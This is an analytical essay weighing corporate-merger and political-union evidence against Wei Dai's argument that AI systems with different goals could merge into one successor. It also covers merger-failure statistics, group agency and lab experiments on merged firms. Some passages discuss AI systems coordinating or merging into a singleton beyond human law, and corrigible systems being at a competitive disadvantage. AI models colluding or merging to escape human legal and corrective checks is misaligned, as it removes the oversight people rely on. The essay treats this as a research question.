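# Corporate mergers and political unions as evidence on whether parties with different goals can become one lasting actor

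## What is the claim about merging AI systems, and how can human unions test it?

A merger of AI systems is a hypothetical arrangement in which two or more systems with different goals agree on a compromise goal, then either hand their resources to one successor that pursues it or rewrite themselves to pursue it. People have long formed similar unions. Companies merge, royal houses bring two kingdoms under one crown, states form federations, and governments amalgamate neighbouring towns. In each case, parties with separate aims become one body, at least on paper. Economists, historians and political scientists have recorded the results, which give indirect evidence on whether parties with different goals can become one lasting actor.

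Writers on AI care about the answer because it affects how many independent powers they should expect once machines are very capable. Separate systems might check one another, trade, or follow a common law. If they merged, people would face a single actor holding everything its predecessors had held. In AI 2027, a widely read forecast from 2025, rival American and Chinese systems agree on a common successor. The reasoning behind such scenarios is much older and began with companies.

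### Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, sent the argument to an email list in July 2008. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considered two present-day corporations that want to cooperate. If they stay separate and trade, they have to haggle over terms and pay to enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs.

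The term "agency cost" comes from economics. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) considers what happens when one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) and lets it make some decisions. The agent has its own aims and will not always do what is best for the principal. Agency cost is the sum of three things. The first is what the principal spends on watching and steering the agent, such as auditors' fees. The second is what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct. The third is the loss that remains because the agent still decides some things differently from how the principal would have liked, such as building a needlessly grand head office that the auditors let pass. Jensen and Meckling thought agency cost arose in every cooperative effort, and gave the writing of their own paper as an example.

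Dai's next step was to ask what would change if the two parties were AI systems. They could build a third AI, give it a goal made from both of theirs, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. He described the goal in the language of decision theory, where a utility function gives each possible outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. The successor would maximise a weighted average:

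U(new) = w × U(A) + (1 − w) × U(B)

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that the two systems set by bargaining. Suppose they can bring about one of three outcomes. The first is worth 10 to A and nothing to B, the second is worth nothing to A and 10 to B, and the third is worth 7 to each. With equal weights, the successor scores the outcomes at 5, 5 and 7 and picks the third, a sensible compromise. If A had bargained successfully for a weight of 0.8, the scores would be 8, 2 and 7, so the successor would pick the first outcome and B would get nothing.

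After that, in Dai's account, the agency costs stop. A merged company has to supervise its managers for as long as it exists, because they always have aims of their own. The two AI systems only have to verify, while building the successor, that it will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, presumably because an existing system could display one program and run another, whereas both parties can watch the new one being built.

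If all this is right, Dai wrote, any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton, meaning one agent with no rivals left. Minds that cannot merge but can alter themselves could instead agree that each will adopt the same combined utility function. He thought this should work just as well if someone, such as a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the agreement. But it might stop short of a singleton, because once only two such groups remain, there is no third party left to trust. The argument also assumes that an intelligent system maximises something. Dai had himself argued against that view, though he thought it might fit whatever goals remained once a system had dealt with those that do not involve maximising.

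Dai began from companies and argued that AI systems would escape the companies' main cost. He would therefore expect companies to merge badly, so a poor corporate record does not by itself refute him. A merger that collapses because managers on both sides protected their own departments shows the cost he thought AI systems could avoid. A merger that collapses because neither side could tell beforehand what the other's business was worth counts more against him, since two AI systems might have the same trouble when they settle the weights. A good record would not prove him right if the unions that lasted did so because somebody held them together by force. To use a union as evidence, we need to know why it held or failed and whether the reason would also apply to agents who can inspect and rewrite goals.

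Within two months Dai had found a difficulty himself. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined one AI that scores 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise, and another with the same goal for staples. They cannot both succeed, but they can both fail, by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each. A weighted-average successor does not help. Say it has a 90 percent chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tries and an 88 percent chance of reaching the staple goal. With equal weights it will go for paperclips every time, and the staple AI, foreseeing this, will refuse to merge. That AI would want something near an even chance, but in standard decision theory a coin toss between two outcomes never ranks above the better of the two, so the successor has no reason to toss the coin. (The original pair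 could toss it before construction and build for the winner, if each trusted the other to honour the result.)

Dai's second case was about differing beliefs. Two AI systems find a locked safe, and each attempt at the combination costs a dollar. Each values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of the dollar at 2, and each is 90 percent sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. Apart, each would try its guess, with an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance, for an expected value of 1.35, so it would leave the safe shut. Both would therefore refuse the merger, although they want the same thing. Dai concluded that AI systems may merge into something that is irrational under standard theory, not that they would stay apart. The example is still relevant to the human record, because differing expectations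 can divide two parties as easily as differing goals.

### The 2019 restatement

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He now expected AI systems to coordinate with one another more easily than people can, and on a larger scale, and he used merging as his example. He drew two consequences from this.

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about what future robots value than about whether robots and people share a law that keeps the peace. He compared the age of vastly superior machines to choosing a country to retire in, since a retiree has few skills to offer and mostly needs neighbours who respect property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people. Dai answered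 that systems able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws among themselves, let alone the same laws, so trying to carry today's legal institutions into that era to protect people would probably be futile.

The other consequence concerned AI safety. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning it lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai pointed out that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or was corrigible in a different way, because the successor would have to both accept and not accept human correction. If the ability to merge makes an AI much more competitive, a safety method that removes it leaves the safe system at a disadvantage. Critics doubted that advanced systems would have goals tidy enough to average.

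A June 2019 sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, returned to companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Dai argued that companies tend to stop growing at a certain size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. A company whose workers were all AI systems devoted to the chief executive's aims would avoid nearly all the costs that come from differing values, and could grow much bigger. Some countries might even place their whole productive economy under one such AI. This version does not require systems with explicit utility functions. It also differs from the 2008 claim, because workers who share the chief executive's aims from the start have nothing to compromise about. Human unions bear mainly on the 2008 claim, in which the parties begin with different goals.

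### Three tests of a union

Whether a union worked depends on which of three tests is used. The simplest is durability, or whether the union continues to exist formally. The second is unity of action, or whether it decides and acts as one, without its parts pursuing separate policies. The third is agreement in aims, or whether its members come to want the same things, so that the union no longer depends on a bargain or on force.

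An invented example shows that a merged company can pass one of the tests of durability, unity of action and agreement in aims while failing another. Suppose a railway and a ferry line merge, and twenty years later the company still has one name, one board and one set of accounts. It passes the test of durability. But the ferry managers earn bonuses only on ferry tickets and have quietly started a coach service to the port. They time their sailings to suit the coaches, so railway passengers arrive to see the boat leaving. The company fails on unity of action because it has two transport policies. Now suppose a new chief executive imposes a joint timetable and dismisses anyone who departs from it. The trains now meet the boats, so the company acts as one. But the ferry managers still think all the money spent on track should go to ships, and they would leave with their fleet if somebody offered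 to buy it. The company still fails as badly on agreement in aims.

A union can also have shared goals and still fail to act as one. Managers who all want the same thing may miss each other's connections because nobody passed on the new timetable. Dai's merged AI is supposed to pass all three tests at once. It would act as one because it is a single agent, and no part of it would want anything except the compromise. A human union that has only lasted a long time therefore gives his claim little support.

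### When does a group count as one agent?

Unity of action needs a closer definition, because people speak loosely of what a company or a country wants. Jensen and Meckling thought this was a mistake. They saw a firm as a legal fiction, a meeting point for contracts among individuals with conflicting objectives. In their view, its "behaviour" resembles that of a market, such as the wheat market, which people don't think of as a person.

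List and Pettit argued the opposite in *Group Agency* (2011), that some groups really are agents over and above their members. List later summarized the conditions in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that set how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act to bring its surroundings closer to what it would like. Firms and states can meet these conditions. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street cannot, and in List's view neither can workers who merely go on strike together. List takes group agents seriously because, he argues, social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, much as physicists cannot explain certain motions without gravity. He added that a group agent may contain deep disagreement and lasting power struggles. On this account, the ferry company under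 its strict chief executive is one agent, however much its managers resent each other.

Voting on everything is not enough to make a group an agent. Suppose a company's three directors vote on whether demand will fall, whether the factory should close if it does, and whether to close the factory.

| | Demand will fall | If it falls, close | Close the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
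| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the board's are not. By majority, the board believes that demand will fall and that a fall means closure, yet it refuses to close the factory. Nobody could act sensibly on that set of views. One remedy that List and Pettit discuss is to vote only on the first two questions and let the answer to the third follow. The board's views are then coherent, but it closes a factory that two of the three directors want open, overruling them on the point they probably care about most. Directors may also vote strategically to prevent this. If Director 2 foresees the closure and votes "no" on the first question against his own belief, the factory stays open.

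A recent mathematical treatment makes the dispute over group agents partly a matter of measurement. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, compare two models of the same events. The detailed model contains every member as a separate decision-maker. The simple one replaces the group by a single decision-maker with a single goal. The group counts as a collective agent if the simple model predicts what the group does, and goes on predicting it when somebody intervenes, for instance by changing what the members want. In slightly simplified notation the requirement is

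P(members)[τ(V); y] = P(single agent)[V\*; ω(y)]

where V stands for the events in the detailed model, V\* for those in the simple one, and τ translates the first into the second. The letter y is an intervention on the members, and ω(y) is the matching intervention on the imagined single agent. The two sides have to agree for every intervention that ω covers. A further condition keeps out trivial cases. A stone behaves exactly like an agent that is indifferent to everything, so the agent's conduct must also change with its circumstances.

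Jørgensen and colleagues tested this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Every citizen benefits from their own country's pollution but is harmed by its local effects and by the world total. These amounts vary, so the citizens disagree. The researchers then changed how much individual citizens gained from pollution and asked whether a model that treated each country as a single actor could predict the new results. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the original outcome.

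How well the single-agent model did depended almost entirely on the voting rule. Where citizens took the median vote, the model had an average error of 0.142, against 1.248 for the baseline. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which uses charges designed to make honest voting the best strategy, the error was 0.062 against 1.254. But where each country let one randomly chosen citizen decide, the single-agent model did worse than the baseline, 5.077 against 4.645. This is a proof of concept with invented citizens, and the researchers chose simplicity over realism. Still, it shows that members who disagree can together act like one agent, and that the rule for reaching decisions can matter as much as the members' opinions. It also makes the older dispute somewhat less sharp, because the votes in the simulation are an equilibrium among individuals, as Jensen and Meckling would describe them,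 and yet the countries still behave like agents under two of the three rules.

What such an agent wants is another matter. Dai's successor pursues an average of its makers' goals, and one might suppose that a joint human body does roughly the same. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, worked out what goal an outside observer would infer from an organisation's choices, given its members' goals and its rule for approving projects. They assumed that members judge with some random error, turned each member's utility into a probability of voting yes, combined the probabilities, and converted the result back into a utility. For two members A and B who must both approve, the answer is

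u(both) = −log(e^(−u(A)) + e^(−u(B)) + e^(−u(A)−u(B)))

which stays close to whichever of u(A), u(B) and their sum is lowest. If either member can approve alone, the organisation instead follows the highest. In their worked example the members' utilities for a gain of x are 5 + x and −5 + 3x, and the organisation considers a bet that wins or loses 10 with equal chances. Under the rule that both must approve, it treats the bet like a certain loss of 2.5. When one approval is enough, it treats the same bet like a certain gain of 4.4. A plain average of the two members would value it at exactly zero. So a merged company or a federation in which each side holds a veto may act as one and still pursue something quite unlike Dai's compromise. It will be more timid than either of its halves, even if every official in it is perfectly loyal.

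### Why each kind of union is an imperfect test

No human union reproduces the step that Dai's argument depends on. People cannot open their aims to inspection or rewrite them by agreement, and they still have private interests after they sign. Each kind of union also has its own shortcomings as a test.

In a corporate merger, the owners on both sides mostly want the same thing, a return on their money. The conflicting aims are those of managers and staff, who rarely make the deal. Often the merger involves little compromise, because one company buys the other and runs it as it pleases. A merger is also easy to undo, because a disappointed owner can sell the acquired business.

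Kingdoms joined under one ruler had aims that differed far more, for example in religion and foreign policy. But many of these unions came about through marriage and inheritance. Two families made the agreement, their subjects had little say in it, and armies sometimes settled what it left open. Such a union may have lasted only because the weaker side could not leave.

Federations are closer to what Dai described. Their founders negotiated, and the seats and powers that a constitution gives each member are somewhat like the weights in his formula. But members keep their own governments and usually their own revenue, and they retain some practical ability to leave. AI systems that handed everything to a successor would lose that ability.

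Town mergers are difficult to use as evidence mainly because national governments have often ordered them and seldom allow the towns to separate again. A merger's durability is therefore almost no evidence of whether the towns have become one actor. But a single reform can merge dozens or hundreds of towns at the same time under the same rules, so researchers can compare them with similar towns that the reform left alone, which they can't do for the union of two crowns.

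## How often are corporate mergers undone?

The claim, common in business, that 70 to 90 percent of corporate mergers fail is mostly based on whether deals made money for shareholders. Morris, reviewing *The M&A Failure Trap* (M&A is short for mergers and acquisitions), quotes two such figures from the book, 70 to 80 percent from studies reported by the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen and 83 percent from the accounting firm KPMG. These figures are weak evidence of how long mergers last, because a company can keep a bad purchase for decades or sell a good one at a profit after three years. To measure that, researchers have had to trace what became of each acquired company.

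### Counting corporate divorces

Finance researchers Henrik Cronqvist and Désirée-Jessica Pély traced 1,365 deals made by large American companies in the S&P 500 between 1983 and 2010. They explain in *M&A Breakups*, a post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that they left out heavily regulated industries such as railroads, purchases of single assets such as aeroplanes, and deals that gave the buyer less than the whole target. They included only deals worth at least $1 million and at least 5 percent of the buyer's market value, so that each was a major step for the buyer.

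They then searched newspapers, databases and company websites for what they call corporate divorces. A divorce occurs when the buyer sells a majority of its ownership of the target or all the target's assets, but not when it sells only some of them, such as half the factories. It also occurs when the buyer makes the target a separate company again, either by giving shares in it to the buyer's shareholders (a spin-off) or by selling shares in it to the public (a carve-out). A divorce can also occur after another company takes over the buyer, if the new owner disposes of the original target.

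By this definition, 46 percent of the deals ended in divorce. Cronqvist and Pély report in a later article, *Why Mergers Fail and How to Spot Trouble Early*, for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that the average divorce came a decade after the purchase. Some divorces followed a change in the target's industry that neither side had foreseen. Unilever bought the diet brand SlimFast for $2.3 billion in 2000, customers moved to low-carbohydrate diets and whole foods, and Unilever sold the brand for much less in 2014. That plan could have failed even if both sides had wanted the same thing. In other cases the two companies were a poor match from the start, often because the buyer didn't know the target's industry.

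One of Cronqvist and Pély's findings is more relevant to the question of aims. Merged companies with similar cultures were about 77 percent less likely to separate than those with very different cultures. Taken literally, if 50 of every 100 very different pairs separated, only 11 or 12 of every 100 similar pairs would. Similarity mattered more when the stock market had reacted badly to the deal than when it had reacted well.

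The measure of culture is indirect. Cronqvist and Pély identified the ancestry groups in the postal district of each company's headquarters and combined this with data on those communities' values from the World Values Survey, an international poll. The score therefore describes a company's neighbours more than its staff. Companies with similar neighbours may also be close together or in related trades, and so know more about each other before they sign. A 77 percent difference is large for such a crude measure, and the study is worth repeating with data on the companies themselves. In their earlier post, Cronqvist and Pély went further and blamed cultural differences for most divorces, but a correlation with postal districts can't support that claim.

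Whether a merger ends also depends on who runs the company. The chance of a divestiture (the sale or spin-off of a business that a company had earlier acquired) rises from 3.6 to 14 percent when a new chief executive takes over. Cronqvist and Pély think the executive who made the purchase puts off admitting a loss to protect their reputation, while a successor has no such reason to wait. Companies seldom say that a divestiture followed a failure. They attributed 48 percent of divestitures to a general "change in strategy" and only 17 percent to poor performance or a mistake.

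If this explanation is right, many mergers outlast their usefulness because of an agency cost, since managers prefer to keep the company together even when its owners would be better off splitting it. Agency costs can therefore make a union last longer as well as make it more expensive. AI systems without these costs might dissolve a bad union sooner than people do, but only if the merger left separate parties who could dissolve it.

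### Are recent mergers more durable?

The share of mergers later undone fell from 71 percent for deals made in the 1980s to 45 percent for those from the 1990s and 28 percent for those from the 2000s. Cronqvist and Pély suggest that buyers have become better at investigating their targets, or that fewer chief executives are willing to admit failure. Recent deals have also had less time to be undone.

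The overall rate was already 46 percent in the earlier post, from 2020, so the researchers had presumably stopped tracking the deals by then. A deal from 1983 could have had 37 years to end, and one from 2009 only 11. For a rough idea of how much this could matter, suppose that mergers never became more durable and that one in 28 of the surviving deals ended each year, a rate that reproduces the figure for the 1980s.

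| Deals from the | Approximate years of observation | Share ended at a constant rate | Share ended according to Cronqvist and Pély |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 34 | 71% | 71% |
| 1990s | 25 | 60% | 45% |
| 2000s | 15 | 42% | 28% |

On these assumptions, the shorter observation period would account for about two-thirds of the fall between the 1980s and the 2000s (29 of 43 percentage points).

But assuming a constant rate may make this explanation look stronger than it is. If most mergers that end do so within ten or fifteen years, further decades of observation would find few more endings. An older study, Kaplan and Weisbach's *The Success of Acquisitions* (1990), offers some evidence of this. By the end of 1989, buyers in its sample had disposed of 47 percent of the companies they acquired before 1978 and 40 percent of those they acquired from 1980 to 1982, a small gap given that the older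 acquisitions had had several more years. If mergers generally follow that pattern, much of the later fall would be real.

The 1980s were unusual, though, because American authorities had relaxed their enforcement of competition law and new methods of finance made it easier to buy companies with borrowed money. Both old and recent acquisitions became easier to sell, which would have narrowed the gap between them. Mergers have probably become somewhat more durable, but measuring by how much will require another ten or fifteen years of data on deals from the 2000s.

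### Is a sale a failure?

Kaplan and Weisbach followed 271 large American acquisitions from 1971 to 1982. Buyers had disposed of 43.9 percent of them by the end of 1989, close to the rate that Cronqvist and Pély later found in a mostly different period. This count includes only targets that buyers had disposed of entirely. Another 17 buyers had sold part of what they bought, and including those would bring the share to about half.

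Other researchers had taken high divestiture rates as evidence that acquisitions, especially those in unfamiliar industries, were mistakes. Kaplan and Weisbach went through press reports and company accounts to see whether this was true. They could classify 108 of the 119 divestitures, and considered only 34 to 50 percent of those unsuccessful. At the lower figure, about one in seven of all 271 acquisitions ended in a sale that they judged a failure. At the higher figure it was one in five. (Some of the acquisitions that buyers kept may have gone badly as well.)

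The press usually gave a reason other than poor performance for the sale. Of the 103 divestitures with a stated reason, 42 percent were attributed to a change of focus or strategy, and 28 percent to raising money for another acquisition or a buyout. Poor performance accounted for 21 percent, though Kaplan and Weisbach suspected that it also lay behind some of the changes of strategy. Where they could compare prices, they found that companies sold their targets for 192 percent of what they had paid. After adjusting for the rise in share prices over the same years, the figure was 90 percent. The same adjusted price was 143 percent of the target's market value before the first takeover announcement. So the buyers had paid somewhat too much, but the businesses were worth more than before.

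Cronqvist and Pély judge their own sample more harshly. In their later article, they report that 43 to 58 percent of divestitures failed to create value for shareholders because the sale price was below the purchase price after adjusting for inflation or the stock market. In their 2020 post, they had classed up to 77 percent of the break-ups as failures. By every count except that 77 percent, roughly half of the separations were not financial failures.

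Kaplan and Weisbach also found that buyers disposed of more than 58 percent of targets outside their own lines of business, but fewer than 16 percent of those in closely related ones. The evidence on whether related acquisitions were more successful was mixed. The researchers classified a larger share of the unrelated acquisitions as failures, but buyers that sold reported a gain about equally often in both groups, and investors had responded about equally well to both kinds of deal.

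Kaplan and Weisbach suggested several other explanations, including that integrating a related business may involve costs the buyer can never recover. A steelmaker that buys another steelmaker may close one set of furnaces and combine the sales offices, leaving no second steelmaker to sell. If it buys a film studio, it can resell the studio more or less intact. Related mergers may therefore last partly because they are hard to undo. Dai's merger would be an extreme case, and an observer could infer very little from its survival about whether it had turned out well for both sides.

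### What buyers keep

Counts of complete separations leave out mergers in which the buyer sold only part of what it acquired. *Post-Merger Restructuring and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala, 2008) used American census data on individual factories to follow 1,483 mergers from 1981 to 2000. Within three years, the buyers had sold 27 percent of the plants they acquired and closed another 19 percent, although most of these mergers would still have counted as intact.

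Maksimovic and colleagues tested whether managers merge companies simply to run something bigger. They found that buyers disposed of plants freely, particularly those at the edges of the target's business. The plants that buyers kept became more productive, while the ones they sold did not. Buyers that made repeated acquisitions were, if anything, more willing to dispose of plants. Managers who simply wanted to run something bigger would have kept most of what they bought, and the plants would not have become more productive. The researchers concluded that buyers mostly keep what they can run well.

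The researchers also compared the plants a buyer had acquired with those it already owned. Buyers got rid of acquired plants at a higher rate, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the plants' characteristics. This is evidence that merged companies act as one in at least one important kind of decision, since a company divided into two hostile halves might be expected to protect the stronger side's plants. The weaker party can still lose a lot when the merged company acts as one. If the target's managers had joined hoping to keep all their plants open, they would have lost almost half of them within three years.

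### Did the deal pay?

The best-known recent figures on whether mergers pay come from the accounting scholars Lev and Gu (2024), who found in *We analyzed 40,000 M&A deals over 40 years* that 70 to 75 percent of acquisitions around the world fail. According to the CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2024), they define failure using trends in sales and in gross margin (the share of sales revenue left after the direct cost of the goods), the share price, and write-offs of goodwill. Goodwill is the part of the purchase price that exceeds the value of the target's identifiable assets, and a company writes it off when it accepts that the extra value it paid for isn't there.

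How these combine makes a great difference. Tiger Team M&A, a consultancy, describes the "70 percent" statistic as a test with three conditions, which match the CFA Institute's list:

- The buyer's sales or margins, or both, grow over the four years after the deal.
- The buyer's share price does not fall.
- The buyer writes off no goodwill.

A deal counts as a failure if it misses any one of the three conditions. Suppose two-thirds of deals meet each condition, independently of the others. Then only 8 deals in 27 meet all three, and the failure rate is 70 percent, even though most deals meet any given condition. In practice, sales, margins and share prices tend to move together, so the real figure would differ, but requiring all three will still tend to push the failure rate up. Many companies that made no acquisitions would also miss one of the first two conditions over a bad four years.

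Steven Kaplan, of the 1990 study, disputed the general claim in Chicago Booth's *Forget What You’ve Read*, some years before Lev and Gu's book. He argued that people look at the wrong company. Suppose A and B are worth $10 billion each, and buying B could save A costs worth $2 billion. B is then worth $12 billion to A. If A pays $15 billion for it, A's shareholders lose $3 billion and B's gain $5 billion. The deal is a failure by the criteria above, yet it raises the combined value of the two companies from $20 billion to $22 billion.

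Kaplan preferred to judge mergers by their announcement return, which is the change in share prices, relative to the market, when a deal becomes public. The combined return for the two companies is usually positive, and the average has been positive over some thirty years. An announcement return is only a forecast by investors, but it has some predictive value. Kaplan and Weisbach had found lower returns for deals that later ended at a loss than for deals that ended at a gain or lasted. Kaplan acknowledged that studies of profits and productivity had given no clear answer, and that buyers who pay with their own shares tend to lose value in later years.

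Takeover contests, in which several companies bid for the same target and only one gets it, give some idea of how the buyer would have done without the deal, which the evidence above does not show. The losers wanted the same purchase, so their later share prices suggest how the winner would have fared if it had lost. Lev and Gu cite such a study, apparently the one by Ulrike Malmendier, Enrico Moretti and Florian Peters, in which the losing bidders outperformed the winners by 20 to 25 percent over three years. This is stronger evidence that the deals hurt the buyers than a fall in the buyers' own share prices. It does not refute Kaplan, because in his example company A loses 30 percent of its value in a deal that benefits the two sets of shareholders taken together.

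Kaplan's example shows a problem with using company mergers to test Dai's claim. A's shareholders would have been better off without the deal, and Lev and Gu explain why a company might agree to one like it by pointing to chief executives' incentives. Many chief executives receive a bonus for completing an acquisition, their pay tends to rise with the size of the company, and those who make many acquisitions stay in office four to five years longer on average. Some mergers therefore happen only because of an agency cost, meaning that executives gain at shareholders' expense. An AI system that decided for itself would have no reason to accept a deal like A's, so the corporate record includes unions that such systems would never have formed.

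Lev and Gu also report that the failure rate of acquisitions has been rising, over roughly the same period in which Cronqvist and Pély found that fewer were undone. If both findings are right, companies have been making worse acquisitions and keeping them longer.

### Kraft Heinz

The food company Kraft Heinz shows how hard it can be to say whether a merger is over. The American investor Warren Buffett and the Brazilian firm 3G Capital set out to buy Heinz in 2013, in a $23 billion deal, and merged it with Kraft in 2015. The share price then fell by about 60 percent in a decade. In September 2025 the company announced that it would split in two. According to Fortune (2025), its executive chair said that its complex structure made it hard to allocate capital and set priorities. Households had also been turning to healthier food. Cronqvist and Pély put more weight on a clash between Kraft's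 attention to its brands and 3G's relentless cost cutting.

Steve Cahillane became chief executive on January 1, 2026 and halted the split within six weeks. He had supported the plan when he accepted the job, but the board had left him free to change his mind, according to Bloomberg's *Kraft Heinz Gave New CEO Wiggle Room to Back Away From Split* (2026). New chief executives often reverse large decisions made before they arrived. Cahillane did this too, but the decision he reversed was to separate, so his case only appears to contradict the finding that new chief executives end mergers.

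By August, Kraft Heinz mentioned its breakup plan mainly in the legal warnings attached to its results. *Kraft Heinz adds $100m to marketing push as breakup plan remains paused* (Inklebarger, 2026) suggested that the pause might be permanent. In early November the company agreed to sell its North American coffee business, including the Maxwell House brand, to a private equity firm. It will keep a 30 percent stake and expects to complete the sale in mid-2027 (Doering, *Kraft Heinz to sell North American coffee business to private equity firm*, 2026). A week later it told investors to expect sales growth in the second half of 2027 (Doering, *Kraft Heinz expects return to growth in 2027*, 2026).

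Kraft Heinz is still an intact merger by Cronqvist and Pély's definition, and the coffee sale will not change that. Its management announced one year that the merger did not work and decided the next year to keep it, but neither decision would appear in a count of divorces.

### Ownership and aims

In these studies, large corporate mergers usually last for years, but buyers eventually part with somewhat more than two-fifths of the companies they acquire. That figure lacks a good comparison, since companies also sell businesses they built themselves. The factory data come closest to providing one, and there the acquired plants fared no worse than similar plants the buyer had owned all along. Some sales that look like failed mergers may therefore be part of the ordinary buying and selling of businesses.

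The figures are much weaker evidence about whether the companies shared the same goals. A company that sells a healthy subsidiary to pay for another purchase may have had no disagreement with it. A merger can also survive because the buyer closed the plants and dismissed the managers who disagreed, or because the chief executive didn't want to admit a mistake. Ownership records would look the same for a merger in which everyone had come to want the same thing.

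These mergers may also have involved no compromise. Cronqvist and Pély, like Kaplan and Weisbach, included only deals that gave the buyer complete ownership. If the buyer pays cash, the target's owners leave, so in Dai's formula the buyer has a weight of 1 and the other side has a weight of 0. Deals in which the buyer pays with its own shares are closer to what Dai had in mind, because both sets of owners keep a stake in the merged company. Such deals seem to turn out worse. Lev and Gu found that the risk of failure grew with the proportion of the price paid in shares, and Kaplan described the later decline in the buyers' value. But Kaplan pointed out that companies tend to pay with shares when they think their shares are overpriced, in which case the share price would have fallen anyway. Maksimovic and colleagues found that the method of payment made no significant difference to which plants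 a buyer kept.

Managers and staff, whose aims are more likely to conflict than shareholders' aims, hardly appear in the statistics on undone mergers. Researchers have studied them through experiments and employee records, and journalists have described how they divided into camps at companies such as the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. The closest measure of shared aims in those statistics is the culture score, which describes the districts around the two companies' separate headquarters. It can help predict which companies will stay together, but it cannot measure whether their people became more alike after the merger.

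## Do merged firms fail because their goals differ?

Cronqvist and Pély find that companies with similar cultures are more likely to stay together. This may be evidence that differing goals break mergers up, but "culture" also covers things that have little to do with goals. In the merged railway and ferry line, for example, the railway's staff may count a train as departed when its doors close, while the ferry crews count a boat as departed when it clears the harbour, so the joint timetable is ten minutes out. This difference of habit would cause trouble even if everyone in the company wanted the same thing. The two sides may also differ in their values, if the crews believe that a decent captain waits for late passengers and the railway staff think they owe punctuality to the people already on board. And the ferry managers may want the company's money for ships simply because they run the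 ships, which is a conflict of interest.

*Lost in Translation?*, a study of cross-border mergers by Ahern, Daminelli and Fracassi, lists mistrust, misunderstanding and mismatched goals together as reasons why employees with different cultural values might coordinate badly. Researchers often can't tell which of these is to blame. A test of Dai's claim has to separate them, because misunderstanding is not evidence of conflicting goals.

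### Merging two private languages

Much of the earlier research on culture in mergers relied on asking employees what their old companies had been like. People who have left don't answer such surveys, and people who went through a successful merger may remember the two companies as more alike than they were. In their 2003 laboratory study, *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer avoided these problems by creating tiny firms, giving each one time to develop a culture, and then merging them.

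Each firm consisted of two students from Caltech or Carnegie Mellon University. Both had the same 16 pictures of offices. In every round the experimenter showed one student, the manager, eight of the pictures in a particular order. The manager described them in any way they liked, and the other student, the employee, had to pick them out in the same order. Each student earned a dollar minus a third of a cent for every second the round took, so a one-minute round paid each of them 80 cents. They swapped roles after each round and played 20 rounds.

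The pairs soon made up private names for the pictures. One pair began with a long description of two men in ties and a woman with short blond hair, all looking at charts on computer screens. After several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". Another picture became "Uday Rao", because a man in it looked like a professor of that name who taught both students. Such names are quick to say, but useless to anyone who wasn't there when they were made up. The average time for a round fell from 249 seconds at the start to 95 in the tenth round and 48 in the twentieth.

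Weber and Camerer then merged the firms in pairs, choosing one firm in each pair at random as the buyer. One of the buyer's students became the permanent manager and the other stayed on as an employee. One student from the acquired firm joined them as a second employee, and the other dropped out. The manager described the pictures to both employees at the same time for ten more rounds.

The average time rose from 48 seconds to 130 in the first round after the merger. Over the first five rounds it was 111 seconds, against 52 in the last five before the merger, and the firms became slower in all 11 mergers. In the first round, the newcomers took 146 seconds. The employees who already knew the manager also slowed down, to 114 seconds, because the manager had to stop and explain references such as "Uday Rao" to the newcomers. By the fourth round both kinds of employee needed about 80 seconds.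 In the last five rounds the average was 61 seconds, 9 seconds slower than before the merger.

Weber and Camerer ran five further sessions to check whether describing pictures to two people is harder than describing them to one. Groups of three that worked together from the start were as fast as the pairs. They also considered the wages saved by having three people do the work of four. With that saving, the merged firm could take up to 69 seconds per round and still be as cost-effective as the two old firms. It reached that speed in the sixth round.

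Nobody in these firms had a reason to want the pictures matched slowly. Their interests were not identical after the merger, because each employee was paid according to their own speed and the manager received the average of the two. The familiar employee would have preferred the manager to go on saying "Uday Rao", and the newcomer would have preferred a full description. But competition for the manager's attention should have helped one employee at the other's expense, and both became much slower. The firms lost most of their efficiency because they had two sets of names for the same things. A real merger that loses money in its first year may have the same problem, so the loss alone is not evidence that the two sides want different things.

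*Organizational codes in the lab* (Camerer and Weber, 2003), a draft about further experiments of this kind, makes the more general point that communication problems are important even in teams whose members share an interest. Camerer and Weber compared the students' names for pictures with the codes a police dispatcher uses to describe a crime scene to an officer. In one of their experiments, groups with a strong shared code did worse when they faced new situations. In another, codes were more efficient when one person invented them all, but groups whose members had taken turns were more satisfied and, in a later game, put more money into a common fund. This suggests that merging companies face a trade-off, since imposing one side's way of working may be faster, but letting both sides contribute may leave people more willing to help each other.

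A list of names for 16 pictures is only a small part of what people mean by a company's culture. Weber and Camerer call it a metaphor and expected real cultures to clash more severely. But the merged students had almost caught up after about 15 minutes of play, and real employees have months or years to learn each other's jargon. So the experiment is better evidence about why mergers go badly at first than about why some end a decade later.

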